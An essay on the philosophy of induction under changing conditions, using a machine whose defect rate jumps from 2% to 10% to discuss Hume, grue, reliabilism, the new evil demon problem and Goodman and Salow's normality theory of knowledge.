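# Induction when circumstances change: reliability, and telling normal from abnormal conditions

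## Inductive procedures and the assumption that circumstances stay the same

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A baker expects tomorrow's loaf to nourish because earlier loaves did. An engineer who has inspected a thousand parts from a machine estimates how many of the next thousand will be faulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes such reasoning as ampliative, meaning that the conclusion has more content than the premises. This extra content makes induction useful, but it also means the conclusion can be false even when every premise is true. For example, the observations may be accurate, but circumstances may then change.

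An *inductive procedure* is a rule for inferring a prediction or generalisation about unobserved cases from observed ones. The *straight rule* is the easiest to put in numbers. It predicts that the future frequency of something will equal the frequency observed so far. If 20 of the first 1,000 parts were defective, the straight rule predicts that 2% of later parts will be defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that the expectation about bread is the same rule with an observed frequency of 100%.

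*Reliability* is the share of a procedure's conclusions that are true, or close enough, in a stated set of circumstances. The circumstances must be stated because reliability depends on them. The straight rule, for example, differs in reliability between a steady machine and one whose cutting tool is wearing out. A *regime* is a period or domain in which the process that produces the observations stays the same. Outcomes can still vary within a regime; a machine with a constant 2% defect rate will occasionally produce two bad parts in a row. A *break* is a change from one regime to another.

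### Hume's question and a narrower one

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known form of an old question, whether anyone has good reason to use such procedures at all. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), he asked what argument leads from "this bread has nourished me" to "other bread that looks like it will nourish me". He allowed only two kinds of argument. Demonstrative arguments, such as those of mathematics, can rule out only what involves a contradiction, and a change in the course of nature involves none, since anyone can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Arguments from experience all depend on the assumption that the future will conform to the past, so using one to support that assumption is circular. A long record of success does not help because, as Bertrand Russell wrote in *On Induction* (1912),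 people have experience of "past futures, but not of future futures". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys many replies, including John Norton's view that each induction rests on its own local facts and attempts by Hans Reichenbach and Gerhard Schurz to vindicate inductive methods without assuming that the world is stable. Many philosophers still think the problem cannot be solved.

Hume's doubt applies equally to every procedure on every day, so it gives the engineer no more reason to worry about the machine on Tuesday than on Monday. If we grant that induction often works, we can ask the narrower question of when a procedure that has worked stops working, and whether the person using it can tell. An answer to Hume would not settle this, because the engineer could have a proof that nature is uniform in its deepest laws and still not know whether the cutting tool had worn.

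Hume's text raises both questions. He wrote that the hidden nature of bodies may change without any change in the qualities we can perceive. "This happens sometimes, and with regard to some objects", he added, and asked why it might not happen always and with regard to all. That last question is the sceptical problem, but such changes do sometimes happen, to bread, machines and much else, and people have to cope with them whatever they think of scepticism. Hume addressed this practical problem in his earlier *Treatise*, where he gave rules for judging causes and effects. He allowed that we can learn a cause from a single experiment, provided that the experimenter first removes "all foreign and superfluous circumstances". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds hardly any scepticism in those rules and reads them as methods for judging when induction is legitimate.

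Russell's chicken illustrates the difference between the two questions. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell told the story partly to raise a sceptical doubt, since our expectation that the sun will rise may be no better founded than the chicken's expectation of food. But he also remarked that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views" of nature's uniformity, which bears on the narrower question. No law of nature failed on the last morning. People feed chickens until they are ready to be eaten, and that regularity held throughout. The chicken's inductive procedure was to extrapolate from only one part of that regularity, the daily feeding.

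Russell's other examples work the same way. Balloons and aeroplanes are exceptions to "unsupported bodies in air fall", but the laws of motion and gravitation cover them as well as the bodies that fall. A collision with a large body could stop the Earth's rotation and falsify the prediction of sunrise without violating those laws. Someone who merely counts sunrises would meet a break. An astronomer who had been tracking the other body would not, or at least not in the same sense, because the astronomer's predictions are based on a process that continues through the collision. So whether something is a break depends partly on which regularity a procedure projects. A break can also lie in the past. Russell noted that the same problem arises when geologists apply present laws to a past that nobody observed.

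The chicken's procedure was very reliable. If it ate on a hundred mornings and died on the next, it was right about 99 times in 100, and reliability as defined above counts errors without weighing how much harm they do. Its evidence was also at its strongest just before it died. On Russell's principle of induction, the more often two things have occurred together, with no failures, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time. He did not think that failures like the chicken's refute the principle, because probability is always relative to the data at hand. Someone who has seen a great many white swans, and has no other relevant data, may argue soundly that all swans are probably white, but should be more careful if he also knows that colour varies a good deal within many species. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it is not much help to the chicken, which lacked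 the further datum and could not have got it from more mornings of the same kind.

### The same data fit change and no change

An example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman suggests that studying its record more carefully would not have helped the chicken. Goodman's example defines a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but the second implies that any emerald first examined after *t* is blue.

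In Goodman's example, the emeralds found later differ from those found earlier, but no stone has to change colour. Many readers think the stones do change, but Chow quotes Goodman's own later remark that a thing need not turn from green to blue to remain grue. The example therefore closely matches the machine, where no finished part goes bad after inspection and any change is in the parts that come afterwards.

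Suppose one hypothesis is that the machine's defect rate is 2% throughout, and another is that it is 2% up to part 1,000 and 10% from then on. If defects occur independently, any particular record with 20 defects in the first 1,000 parts has the same probability on both hypotheses, 0.02²⁰ × 0.98⁹⁸⁰, so the record does not favour either. If the engineer had inspected 10,000 parts and the rate had stayed near 2%, the data would have counted heavily against a jump after part 1,000, but not at all against a jump after part 10,000. A longer stable record is evidence only against changes that would already have shown up in it.

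Norton (2003) points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that people knew before Goodman that a pattern can continue in many ways. In 1874 the economist and logician W. S. Jevons had collected number patterns that hold up to a point and then fail. Goodman added an argument from symmetry, which answers the obvious objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a time. If we take "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) as the basic words, "green" becomes the word whose definition mentions a time: grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen. Goodman concluded that no account of induction could favour green over grue on the evidence.

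Norton replies that the symmetry is perfect only in contrived settings, such as an imaginary world containing almost nothing but emeralds. Ordinarily, facts outside the two descriptions distinguish them, and an account of induction may use those facts. He thinks the example instead discredits simple enumerative induction, which projects any observed regularity and cannot take such facts into account. This seems right. For the machine, the age of the cutting tool, a new supplier of steel or a missed service would all bear on whether the 2% rate will continue, but the straight rule uses only the tally of good and bad parts, which includes none of these facts. Goodman's example therefore shows that the tally alone cannot make a jump at part 1,001 unlikely, though other facts still can.

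### What sampling guarantees assume

The simplest statistical guarantees about frequencies depend on the observations being *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. For the machine, this means that every part has the same chance *p* of being defective, and that one defect makes the next neither more nor less likely. The observed frequency in *n* parts then has a standard error, roughly its typical distance from *p*, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The probability that the observed frequency is close to *p* also tends to one as *n* grows (Bernoulli's law of large numbers).

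The assumption has two halves, independence and identical distribution. Independence lets chance errors cancel, which is why the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*. If defects come in clusters, say because one bad steel bar spoils forty parts, a thousand parts contain much less information than the formula implies. Identical distribution makes the past average an estimate of the chance that the next part is bad. Without it, the past average may combine several defect rates, and the machine may not be running at any of them now.

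Some philosophers have tried to answer Hume with Bernoulli's result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Williams and later David Stove argued that most large samples match the population they come from, so the sample we have very probably does too. Critics objected that this holds only if every possible sample was equally likely to be drawn. Defenders answered that we need not know the draw was random, as long as we have no reason to think it favoured certain individuals.

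A sample used to predict later cases may be unrepresentative because it cannot include them. A sample that ends at part 1,000, for example, could not have included part 1,500. If conditions stay the same, this does no harm, since early and late parts are alike in the relevant respect. If conditions change, the sample comes from the wrong population, and making it larger will not help. The guarantee of the estimate's accuracy depends on conditions staying the same, so it cannot also be evidence that they will.

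Ian Hacking, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguished a method that is usually right from a conclusion that is credible on each occasion of use. Even when circumstances stay the same, Bernoulli's theorem supports only the former. It concerns the share of conclusions that come out close to the truth over many uses, and it does not certify any particular estimate.

### Long memory and short memory

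Now let the machine change. It makes 2% defective parts for 1,000 parts, and then, with no outward sign, 10%. One engineer follows the straight rule and counts the whole record. Another counts only the last 100 parts. On average their estimates run as follows:

| Parts since the break | Whole record | Last 100 parts | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2% | 10% from the next part on |
| 50 | 2.4% | 6% | 10% |
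| 100 | 2.7% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 7,000 | 9.0% | 10% | 10% |

After 100 more parts, the whole record contains about 30 defects in 1,100, or 2.7%, which would look like a small drift to anyone who did not know what had happened. Once 1,000 parts have been added, it contains 120 defects in 2,000, or 6%, a rate at which the machine has never run. The i.i.d. formula gives a standard error of about half a percentage point for this estimate, so it looks precise even though it is four points off.

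After *m* further parts, the estimate falls short of the true rate by 80/(1,000 + *m*), because the first 1,000 parts would have contained 80 more defects at the new rate. The estimate comes within one percentage point of the true rate after 7,000 further parts. Had the stable period lasted for 10,000 parts, this would take 70,000. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the stable period, which is worrying because people trust a procedure more the longer it has worked.

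The short window has a disadvantage too, because its estimate is less precise while the machine is stable. In that period the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for the last 100 parts, against 0.44 for the full record of 1,000. About one in twenty blocks of 100 parts will contain five or more defects even when the defect rate is still 2%. An engineer who stops the line whenever the defect rate in the window reaches 5% will therefore stop it fairly often for no reason, whereas the rate in a full record of 1,000 would practically never reach 5% by chance.

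So long memory makes estimates more accurate in a stable regime but biases them after a break, by an amount that depends on the size of the break. If the defect rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%, the old data would have biased the full-record estimate by at most half a percentage point. That is well below the ordinary noise of the window, so the engineer with the long memory would still have had the better estimate. Discarding old data improves the estimate only when the world has changed by more than the noise that comes with a smaller sample.

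Neither engineer can choose the best memory without knowing whether a break is coming and how large it will be, and the tally shows neither. If a procedure was reliable over its first 1,000 parts, will it stay reliable after them? If the machine then runs at 10% for years, is 2% still the normal rate for judging the procedure, or was the good period the exception? And can anyone recognise the break before the bad parts leave the building?

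## Whether an inference stays justified outside normal circumstances

After the machine breaks unnoticed, the engineer who counts the whole record still predicts that about two of the next hundred parts will be bad. His prediction is false, but whether it is also unjustified is a separate question. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief) have argued about a closely related question for forty years. Many of them think a procedure should be judged only by its record in normal circumstances, so failures elsewhere need not discredit it. They then have to say which circumstances are normal, and why success in them should help justify a belief formed outside them. Nearly all of this argument is about perception, and only some of it applies to induction.

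### Reliability where the procedure is in use

Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman (1979) concluded from this contrast, in *What Is Justified Belief?*, that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. *Warrant* is the property that makes a belief epistemically justified, whether or not the belief is true. According to simple reliabilism, a belief has warrant if the process behind it is reliable in the world where the believer uses it. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief.

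Goldman applied this to inference from samples. A belief about a population is better justified when it rests on a random or varied sample than on a narrow sector of the population, and he thought this was because narrow samples lead to more errors. Because even good reasoning will often go wrong if it starts from false premises, he required only that reasoning be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true.

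He left open whether reliability depends on actual long-run frequency or on what would happen in realistic alternative situations. He thought ordinary people never have to choose between the two, because they assume that the frequency observed so far will hold in both. After a break that assumption fails, since the engineer's excellent record so far will be followed by a poor one.

Goldman also admitted that he could not say how broadly to describe a process. The engineer is both "predicting from observed frequencies", which has worked for many people in many places, and "predicting from this machine's old tally after its tool has worn", which has never worked. A process described so narrowly that it has only one instance counts as either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

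The best-known objection to simple reliabilism is the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen first published with Keith Lehrer in 1983. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* illustrates it with two characters. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her exact psychological duplicate, but she floats in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences, so nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Vicki responds to her experience exactly as Norma does and has no reason to distrust it, so many philosophers judge her beliefs to be equally justified, but simple reliabilism implies that they have no justification at all. This question of how to assess the victim differs from Descartes' older demon problem, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains, was the sceptical worry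 that none of us can tell from our own experience that we are not such a victim.

Internalists, who think that justification depends only on what goes on in the believer's mind, take this to refute reliabilism. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded that "reliability has nothing to do with epistemic justification".

The brain-in-a-vat case has an everyday inductive version. Two engineers, checking different machines, have each counted 20 defects in 1,000 parts, and each predicts a 2% defect rate for the next hundred. The first machine will stay as it is, but the second machine's tool has just worn out. The engineers have the same evidence and reason in the same way, but only the first is now using a reliable procedure.

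### Goldman's normal worlds

In 1979 Goldman considered judging a process by its record in a "non-manipulated environment", one that nobody has arranged to fit or frustrate people's beliefs. Graham objects that people rearrange their surroundings all the time, and nobody loses justification for perceptual beliefs by turning on the lights at night. Goldman also considered counting a process as justifying if it is reliable in our world, but he objected that a benevolent demon, "lazy until now", might soon start making our wishes come true. If the whole long run counts, wishful thinking would then be reliable today because of a change that nobody has any sign of yet.

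In his book *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he gave a more developed answer. He now assessed systems of rules for forming beliefs, and he required them to be reliable in *normal worlds*. Mattey explains in his university lecture notes, *Reliabilism*, that these are the possible worlds consistent with our general beliefs about the kinds of objects, events and changes that occur in the actual world. A world run by a deceiving demon is not normal in this sense, so failing there does not count against perception, and Vicki's beliefs are justified. They would still be justified even if our own world turned out to be run by such a demon.

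Excusing a process that fails in extreme conditions seems natural. But Mattey points out that "normal" then means something like "typical", while Goldman's normal worlds depend on what we believe.

Goldman abandoned the view in 1988. He could not say which of our general beliefs should count, or whether "our" meant all humans or only present-day philosophers who speak English. Very different worlds might also fit whichever beliefs he chose, and it was unclear whether a process had to be reliable in all of them. Pollock and Cruz later added that the beliefs used to define normal worlds might themselves be unjustified. For example, normal worlds would contain witches if most people believed in witchcraft.

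He also gave a counterexample, which he credited to Cohen. In it, people live in a world with clairvoyance waves, which they detect as accurately as we detect light and sound. Clairvoyance is not reliable in worlds that fit our beliefs about our own, so on the normal-worlds view these people's clairvoyant beliefs are unjustified. That seems wrong, since they track their surroundings as well as we track ours.

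Ernest Sosa tried to keep a fixed standard by tying it to the world of whoever makes the judgement. On this view, the clairvoyants are right to call their beliefs justified, and we are right to deny it. Graham rejects this result, which seems hard to accept.

Induction raises a further difficulty for the definition in terms of normal worlds. Our general beliefs about the actual world include beliefs about change, such as the belief that cutting tools wear out, so a normal world can contain a machine with a worn tool. Vicki's errors don't count against her justification, because her predicament is bizarre, but the engineer's errors with a worn tool do count against his. His rule has to be reliable across worlds with sharp tools and worn ones, which depends on how often tools wear out and how long the rule takes to adjust to the wear.

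Goldman replaced his appeal to normal worlds with a distinction between strong and weak justification. A belief is strongly justified only if the method behind it is reliable in the believer's own world and those close to it. A belief is weakly justified if the method is unreliable but the believer uses it blamelessly, meaning that he does not believe it is unreliable, has no reliable way of telling that it is, and trusts no other process that would reveal the fault. Goldman's example was a member of a pre-scientific culture who predicts the future by astrology because everyone around him approves of it. Vicki's beliefs are weakly but not strongly justified.

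### Normal conditions as formative conditions

Other philosophers kept the appeal to normal circumstances but stopped defining them by our beliefs. Jarrett Leplin, quoted in Christensen's *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism*, defines a reliable method as one that "wouldn't produce or sustain false beliefs in normal conditions". This leaves open what makes conditions normal. Tyler Burge answered that question for perception in 2003. On his account, a perceptual system came to represent shapes, distances and so on through a history of causal contact with them, and its normal conditions are the ones that help explain how this happened. These conditions hold in only a small part of the actual universe, and they could also hold in a world quite unlike ours.

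The clairvoyants are not a problem for this account. Their capacity developed in the presence of clairvoyance waves, so those are its normal conditions, and it is reliable in them. Vicki's perceptual states are of a kind that is reliable in normal conditions, and Burge holds that this is enough to warrant her beliefs even though she is not in those conditions now.

Graham extends the idea from perception to anything that has a function. He starts from Larry Wright's analysis, on which the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why hearts exist. Hearts also make a noise, but that is not why we have them. A malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping blood, since it exists partly because earlier hearts pumped. Things can acquire functions through natural selection, but also through trial-and-error learning, which keeps or drops responses depending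 on their effects. Normal conditions are the conditions in which the thing acquired its function.

This makes Graham's version more useful for induction. People may well have kept a rule for predicting defects because it gave them true predictions, but the rule does not get its content from causal contact the way Burge says perceptual states do.

Having a function does not guarantee reliability. The function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, but only one in millions does. Burge's example is a rabbit whose sense of danger is mostly wrong. The rabbit may do well to have it, since a needless dash does little harm and a missed fox can be fatal, but the danger signal gives no warrant for believing that a fox is there. The same goes for an engineer who stops the line at every suspicious cluster of defects, which may be a good policy even if most of the alarms are false. Graham holds that epistemic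 warrant requires a process whose function is to produce true beliefs *reliably*.

He then divides warrant into grades:

- **Grade one** requires that the belief come from a process with this function, that the believer acquired the process in the right way, and that the process is working normally. It does not require normal conditions, so Vicki's beliefs have it.
- **Grade two** requires all of this and also that the believer is in normal conditions. Norma's beliefs have it and Vicki's do not.

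A grade-two belief is very likely to be true but can still be false, because a process that works properly in normal conditions may sometimes produce false beliefs. Graham describes higher grades that add truth and protection against nearby errors, but he commits himself only to the first two grades.

### Why warrant might outlast reliability

Graham asks why, even if Burge is right about which conditions are normal, reliability in those conditions should give any warrant to someone who is no longer in them. Warrant is supposed to be a good way of reaching the truth, and Vicki's perception does not get her close to it.

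Some reliabilists conclude that Vicki has no warrant. Graham, following Sosa, calls this the "heroic" response. He lists Sanford Goldberg, Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons among its defenders, though Goldberg has since told Graham that he has changed his mind. Defenders usually grant that Vicki is rational, and they think this explains why so many people take her beliefs to be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a related reply based on Timothy Williamson's suggestion that a person's evidence is just what they know. On this reply, Vicki has less evidence than Norma because she knows less, so the two were never in the same position.

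Burge's argument for the opposite verdict is roughly that warrant requires reliability, but no perceptual capacity is reliable in every possible world, so only some kinds of reliability can matter. Accidental reliability doesn't matter, which leaves reliability in the conditions that explain the capacity's nature. Since only those conditions matter, Burge concludes, failures elsewhere are irrelevant. Graham calls this last step "a complete non-sequitur". Someone can agree that warrant requires reliability in normal conditions and still hold that it lapses outside them. Burge has a good answer to the internalist who thinks reliability never matters, but not to the heroic reliabilist.

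Saying that Vicki's perception would be reliable in normal conditions does not help, because she is not in them. Similarly, the Scottish banknotes in Graham's wallet would buy coffee in Glasgow, but they won't in New Jersey.

Graham himself argues that grade-one warrant persists because normal functioning persists. A car on a garage lift cannot take anyone anywhere, yet everything in it may be working as it should. A heart that surgeons keep beating in a dish pumps no blood, but it may be beating normally. Vicki's perception likewise functions normally without producing true beliefs. Graham points to the definition of normal functioning to show that it is a kind of *warrant*. To function normally is to work in the way that reliably produced true beliefs when the capacity acquired its function. Vicki's perception therefore meets a standard defined in terms of true belief, even though her own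 beliefs are false.

This argument is better than Burge's, but a heroic reliabilist can still reject it. The Scottish note is also properly printed, by a standard that exists because people can buy things with such notes in Scotland, but it still can't be used to buy coffee in New Jersey. Both sides agree that Vicki's mind works properly, that she is rational and that her perception is misleading her. Part of the remaining disagreement is about how much the word "warrant" should cover.

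The rest is more substantial, because Graham's grade one is harder to get than rationality. Natural selection can produce perceptual systems that were never reliable, even in the conditions that formed them. A creature with such a system could have the same experiences as Norma and reason just as well, and Graham would say that its perceptual beliefs have no warrant in any circumstances. He calls this "the truth in heroism". For him, past success distinguishes warranted belief from merely rational belief. Past success is also the main thing in favor of an inductive procedure.

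### What carries over to induction

Papineau, in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, applies reliabilism to induction. He argues that to avoid error, we have to acquire processes that generally yield true beliefs in the first place. We cannot instead sort through our beliefs and throw out the false ones, because to believe something is already to take it as true. Reliability is enough for this purpose, even without certainty, so it is no objection to induction that its conclusions could be false.

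Papineau says we can find out whether induction is reliable by looking at how past inductions turned out. This inference is itself inductive, but he distinguishes assuming the conclusion as a premise from using the rule whose reliability is at issue, and his argument does only the second. It would not persuade someone who refuses to reason inductively, but he means it only for people who already use induction and have found no particular reason to distrust it.

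The engineer may have such a reason, and Papineau's general defence does not extend to a procedure as crude as the straight rule. He calls simple enumeration "downright unreliable", citing Goodman's argument, Russell's chicken, and the Newtonian physicists who expected acceleration always to be inversely proportional to rest mass. He thinks good inductive practice works by elimination. For example, medical researchers established that a herpes virus causes chickenpox by starting with a limited range of candidates and ruling out the others, not by accumulating cases.

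Elimination works only if the true cause is among the candidates. In Papineau's reconstruction of the chickenpox case, viruses must be the only possible causes of infectious diseases that do not respond to antibiotics. That claim needs support from a more general claim about what can cause disease, which needs support from a still more general one, and so on. He tentatively suggests that this regress ends in basic physics. Elimination can also fail when circumstances change, since a new kind of infectious agent would make the old list of candidates incomplete.

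Papineau adds in a note that a reliable process should be present *because* it is reliable, whether through evolution, learning or education. This fits Graham's account of functions well. An inductive habit that someone learned and kept because it gave true predictions can have a function, and so it can have formative conditions. The account therefore extends to induction, but it doesn't justify the same confidence there as it does for perception. Human vision developed over countless generations in many different places. The engineer may have settled on his rule over a thousand parts, with one tool and one supplier of steel, and nobody recorded which of these conditions its success depended on. Over so short a history, trial and error can also keep a rule that succeeded only by luck.

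It is also unclear which history of the rule to use. Papineau suggests describing a process by the features that explain why someone adopted it. If the engineer adopted the straight rule because it had worked on this machine, its formative conditions are narrow and exclude a worn tool. If he learned it in training because it works tolerably well on machines in general, those machines presumably included many whose tools wore out. The break then falls within normal conditions, and his false prediction is one of the ordinary errors that Graham's grade two allows. Graham's account does not settle which description is right, and for a learned rule both may be true.

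### The engineer just after the break

The heroic verdict is that the engineer's prediction loses its warrant at part 1,001, although nothing about him or his evidence has changed since part 1,000. He is worse off than Vicki in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lyons allows that her inferences are still conditionally reliable, since it is her perceptual beliefs that mislead her. The engineer has counted correctly, so his premises are all true, but his inference from the tally to the next hundred parts fails.

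On Graham's account, the prediction keeps grade-one warrant provided that the straight rule has the function of predicting reliably, but it loses grade-two warrant if the rule's formative conditions were narrow. For a customer deciding whether to accept the next hundred parts, this verdict is much the same as the heroic one, because grade-one warrant doesn't indicate how many of them will be bad. Grade one matters more in judging the engineer, because it distinguishes him from a colleague who guessed 2%.

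On Papineau's standard, by contrast, relying on the tally alone was a mistake from the start, even while every prediction was coming true. People acquire a procedure without knowing exactly where they will use it, so they should want one that is reliable across all the circumstances their information leaves open. They may ignore very improbable circumstances if they settle for something less than full belief. An engineer can then ignore demons and vats, but not worn tools, at least if the engineer knows that tools wear out every few thousand parts. Papineau is writing about knowledge, but he thinks the same arguments apply to rationality. His verdict seems the most useful of the three because the engineer could have acted on it before the break.

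New evidence could change any of these verdicts. Graham's warrant is only *prima facie*, meaning that reasons for doubt can defeat it, and Goldman's weak justification lasts only while the engineer has no reliable way of telling that his method has failed. At part 1,001, the tally gives him no such way. By part 1,100, about ten of the last hundred parts will be bad. A machine with a steady 2% defect rate would produce that many less than once in ten thousand blocks of a hundred. If the engineer is still looking only at the whole record by then, he is no longer blameless. The evidence became available to him somewhere between those two points, but Mattey notes that Goldman conceded that "available" is vague.

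## Why abnormal circumstances are hard to recognise from within

Until the first bad parts appear, the tally looks the same whether or not the machine has just changed. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow (2022) think that people in normal circumstances often know things their evidence doesn't entail, and that people with the same evidence in abnormal circumstances know less. (Jeremy Goodman is not the Nelson Goodman of the grue example.) On their view, someone who relies on the tally can know that the machine has stayed the same when it has, even though the tally doesn't rule out a recent change.

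Burge and Graham defined normal conditions by a capacity's history. Goodman and Salow instead compare whole situations and ask which ones a person can rule out. They don't put much weight on the word "normal", and suggest that readers use "plausible" if they find it more natural.

### Two relations and five principles

Goodman and Salow's main example is Bjorn, who steps on a cheap digital scale that reads 175.4 pounds. The scale is too crude for him to learn his exact weight, so at best he learns that it lies in some interval around 175.4. They want to explain how wide that interval is.

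A situation, in their sense, settles how the world is, what time it is and what evidence the person has. They relate situations in two ways:

- *w* ≽ *v* means that *w* is *at least as normal as* *v*.
- *w* ≫ *v* means that *w* is *sufficiently more normal than* *v*.

Every situation is at least as normal as itself, and if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*. No situation is sufficiently more normal than itself, and *w* ≫ *v* implies *w* ≽ *v*. If *a* ≽ *b*, *b* ≫ *c* and *c* ≽ *d*, then *a* ≫ *d*. The theory needs both relations because a small difference in normality isn't enough for knowledge. For example, an error of a tenth of a pound is slightly less normal than no error, but Bjorn cannot rule it out.

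Let *E*(*w*) be the set of situations compatible with a person's evidence in *w*, and *K*(*w*) the set compatible with what she knows there. The theory then consists of five principles:

| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Whatever she knows is true, so she can never rule out her actual situation | *w* ∈ *K*(*w*) |
| Evidential knowledge | She knows whatever her evidence entails | *v* ∉ *E*(*w*) ⇒ *v* ∉ *K*(*w*) |
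| Inductive knowledge | She can rule out any situation sufficiently less normal than her own | *w* ≫ *v* ⇒ *v* ∉ *K*(*w*) |
| Inductive limits | She can rule out a situation that fits her evidence only if another that fits it is sufficiently more normal | *v* ∈ *E*(*w*), and *u* ≫ *v* for no *u* ∈ *E*(*w*) ⇒ *v* ∈ *K*(*w*) |
| Convexity | If she cannot rule out *u*, she cannot rule out anything that fits her evidence and is at least as normal as *u* | *v* ∈ *E*(*w*), *u* ∈ *K*(*w*), *v* ≽ *u* ⇒ *v* ∈ *K*(*w*) |

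In the simplest model of the scale, the situations that fit Bjorn's evidence differ only in his weight. One situation is at least as normal as another if his weight in it is at least as close to 175.4 pounds, and sufficiently more normal if his weight is closer by at least one pound. Suppose Bjorn weighs exactly 175.4 pounds. Inductive knowledge implies that he can rule out every weight a pound or more away, and inductive limits implies that he can't rule out any nearer weight. So he knows that he weighs between 174.4 and 176.4 pounds.

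Now suppose he weighs 173.4 pounds and the scale still reads 175.4. By factivity, he cannot rule out 173.4. By convexity, he also cannot rule out any weight at least as close to the reading, so he cannot rule out any weight from 173.4 to 177.4. He has the same evidence as before but knows less, because the scale is further off.

The five principles don't settle whether he can rule out 173.3, which is slightly less normal than his actual weight. Goodman and Salow describe one version of the theory on which he can, and another on which he can't because knowledge always requires a margin for error. The second version suits philosophers who follow Timothy Williamson in doubting that the range of possibilities a person can't rule out could end exactly at the actual one. The results below about the inspector hold on both versions.

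A cruder theory would sort situations only into normal and abnormal. Goodman and Salow attribute a version of this theory to Daniel Greco and link it to the uniformity assumption that Hume discussed. It seems too harsh, because it implies that anyone in an abnormal situation knows only what the evidence entails. When the scale is two pounds off, Bjorn still knows that he doesn't weigh 300 pounds. Similarly, an inspector should lose less knowledge when the defect rate drifts from 2% to 3% than when it jumps to 10%.

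### The inspector's two situations

Suppose an inspector has the same tally of 20 defects in 1,000 parts in two situations. In *N* the machine is unchanged, and in *B* its tool has just worn out. Her evidence is the same in both, so each situation is compatible with her evidence in the other. Assume that *N* is sufficiently more normal than *B*.

If she is in *N*, she can rule out *B* by induction. She therefore knows that the machine has not just changed, although her evidence doesn't entail it.

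Suppose she is in *B*. She cannot rule out *B*, because she can only know what is true (factivity). She cannot rule out *N* either, because it fits her evidence and is at least as normal as *B* (convexity). So she doesn't know whether the machine has changed.

Someone in the normal situation, *N*, can know that she is not in the abnormal one, *B*, but someone in *B* cannot rule out that she is in *N*. In *N* she would know that the machine was unchanged. In *B* she doesn't know this, and she cannot tell that she doesn't, because for all she knows she is in *N*. This makes the abnormal situation hard to recognise from within.

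The inspector's beliefs are the same in both situations. According to Goodman and Salow, a person justifiably believes exactly what holds in every situation that fits her evidence, excluding any that is sufficiently less normal than another. What she justifiably believes depends only on her evidence. The inspector in *B* therefore has a false but justified belief that the machine is unchanged. Contrary to the heroic verdict, she loses her knowledge but keeps her justification.

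Convexity also covers people whose beliefs happen to be true in abnormal circumstances. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. If the clock shows noon, it would have been equally normal to look at it at 12:15, so the person cannot rule out 12:15 and doesn't know that it is about noon. Similarly, an inspector who reads a jammed defect counter that happens to show the right total doesn't know the total.

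### Why closeness gives the wrong answer

Many philosophers think that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is *safe*, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. In a simple version of this idea, a person can rule out a situation that fits her evidence if and only if it is not close to her own. Closeness is symmetric, so if *N* is close to *B*, then *B* is close to *N*. If the two are close, the inspector in *N* cannot know that the machine has stayed the same. If they are not close, the inspector in *B* can know from her tally that the machine has changed, even though nothing in the tally indicates a change.

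Some philosophers accept results like the second. Goodman and Salow cite Ofra Magidor's argument that, if knowledge is safe belief, a brain securely kept in a vat can know that it is in a vat. They also cite Andrew Bacon's view that if a fair coin is going to land heads 1,000 times in a row, you are already in a position to know that it won't land heads about half the time. Goodman and Salow find such results hard to believe. They allow that a safety theorist could define closeness so that it isn't symmetric, but say that normality is already asymmetric.

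Their theory also differs from reliabilism, because a procedure's unsuspected reliability doesn't increase what someone knows. If Bjorn's cheap-looking scale is really a laboratory instrument, he learns no more from its reading than he would from an ordinary scale with the same error. What he learns depends on his background evidence about scales, which comes from what others have told him or from weighing objects of known weight. The inspector likewise needs some evidence about how often tools wear out, and if her machine is exceptionally steady but she has no reason to think so, she gains no extra knowledge.

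### Using probability to rank situations

The inspector's knowledge depended on the assumption that *N* is sufficiently more normal than *B*. In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) propose a way to check such assumptions. They start with a question, such as "Has the machine just changed?", and count one situation as at least as normal as another if its true answer is at least as probable, given the evidence, as the other's. Let τ(*w*) be the probability that the actual situation is no more normal than *w*. Then *w* is sufficiently more normal than *v* (*w* ≫ *v*) when 1 − τ(*v*)/τ(*w*) is at least some threshold, such as 99%.

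If the chance that the tool wore out just now is 0.1%, then τ(*N*) is 1 and τ(*B*) is 0.001. The result is 0.999, which passes the threshold, so the inspector in *N* knows that the machine is unchanged. If the chance is 5%, because tools of this kind fail often, the result is 0.95, which doesn't pass. She then doesn't know that the machine is unchanged, even when it is. This seems right, and it makes her knowledge depend partly on how often such tools fail, which she can investigate.

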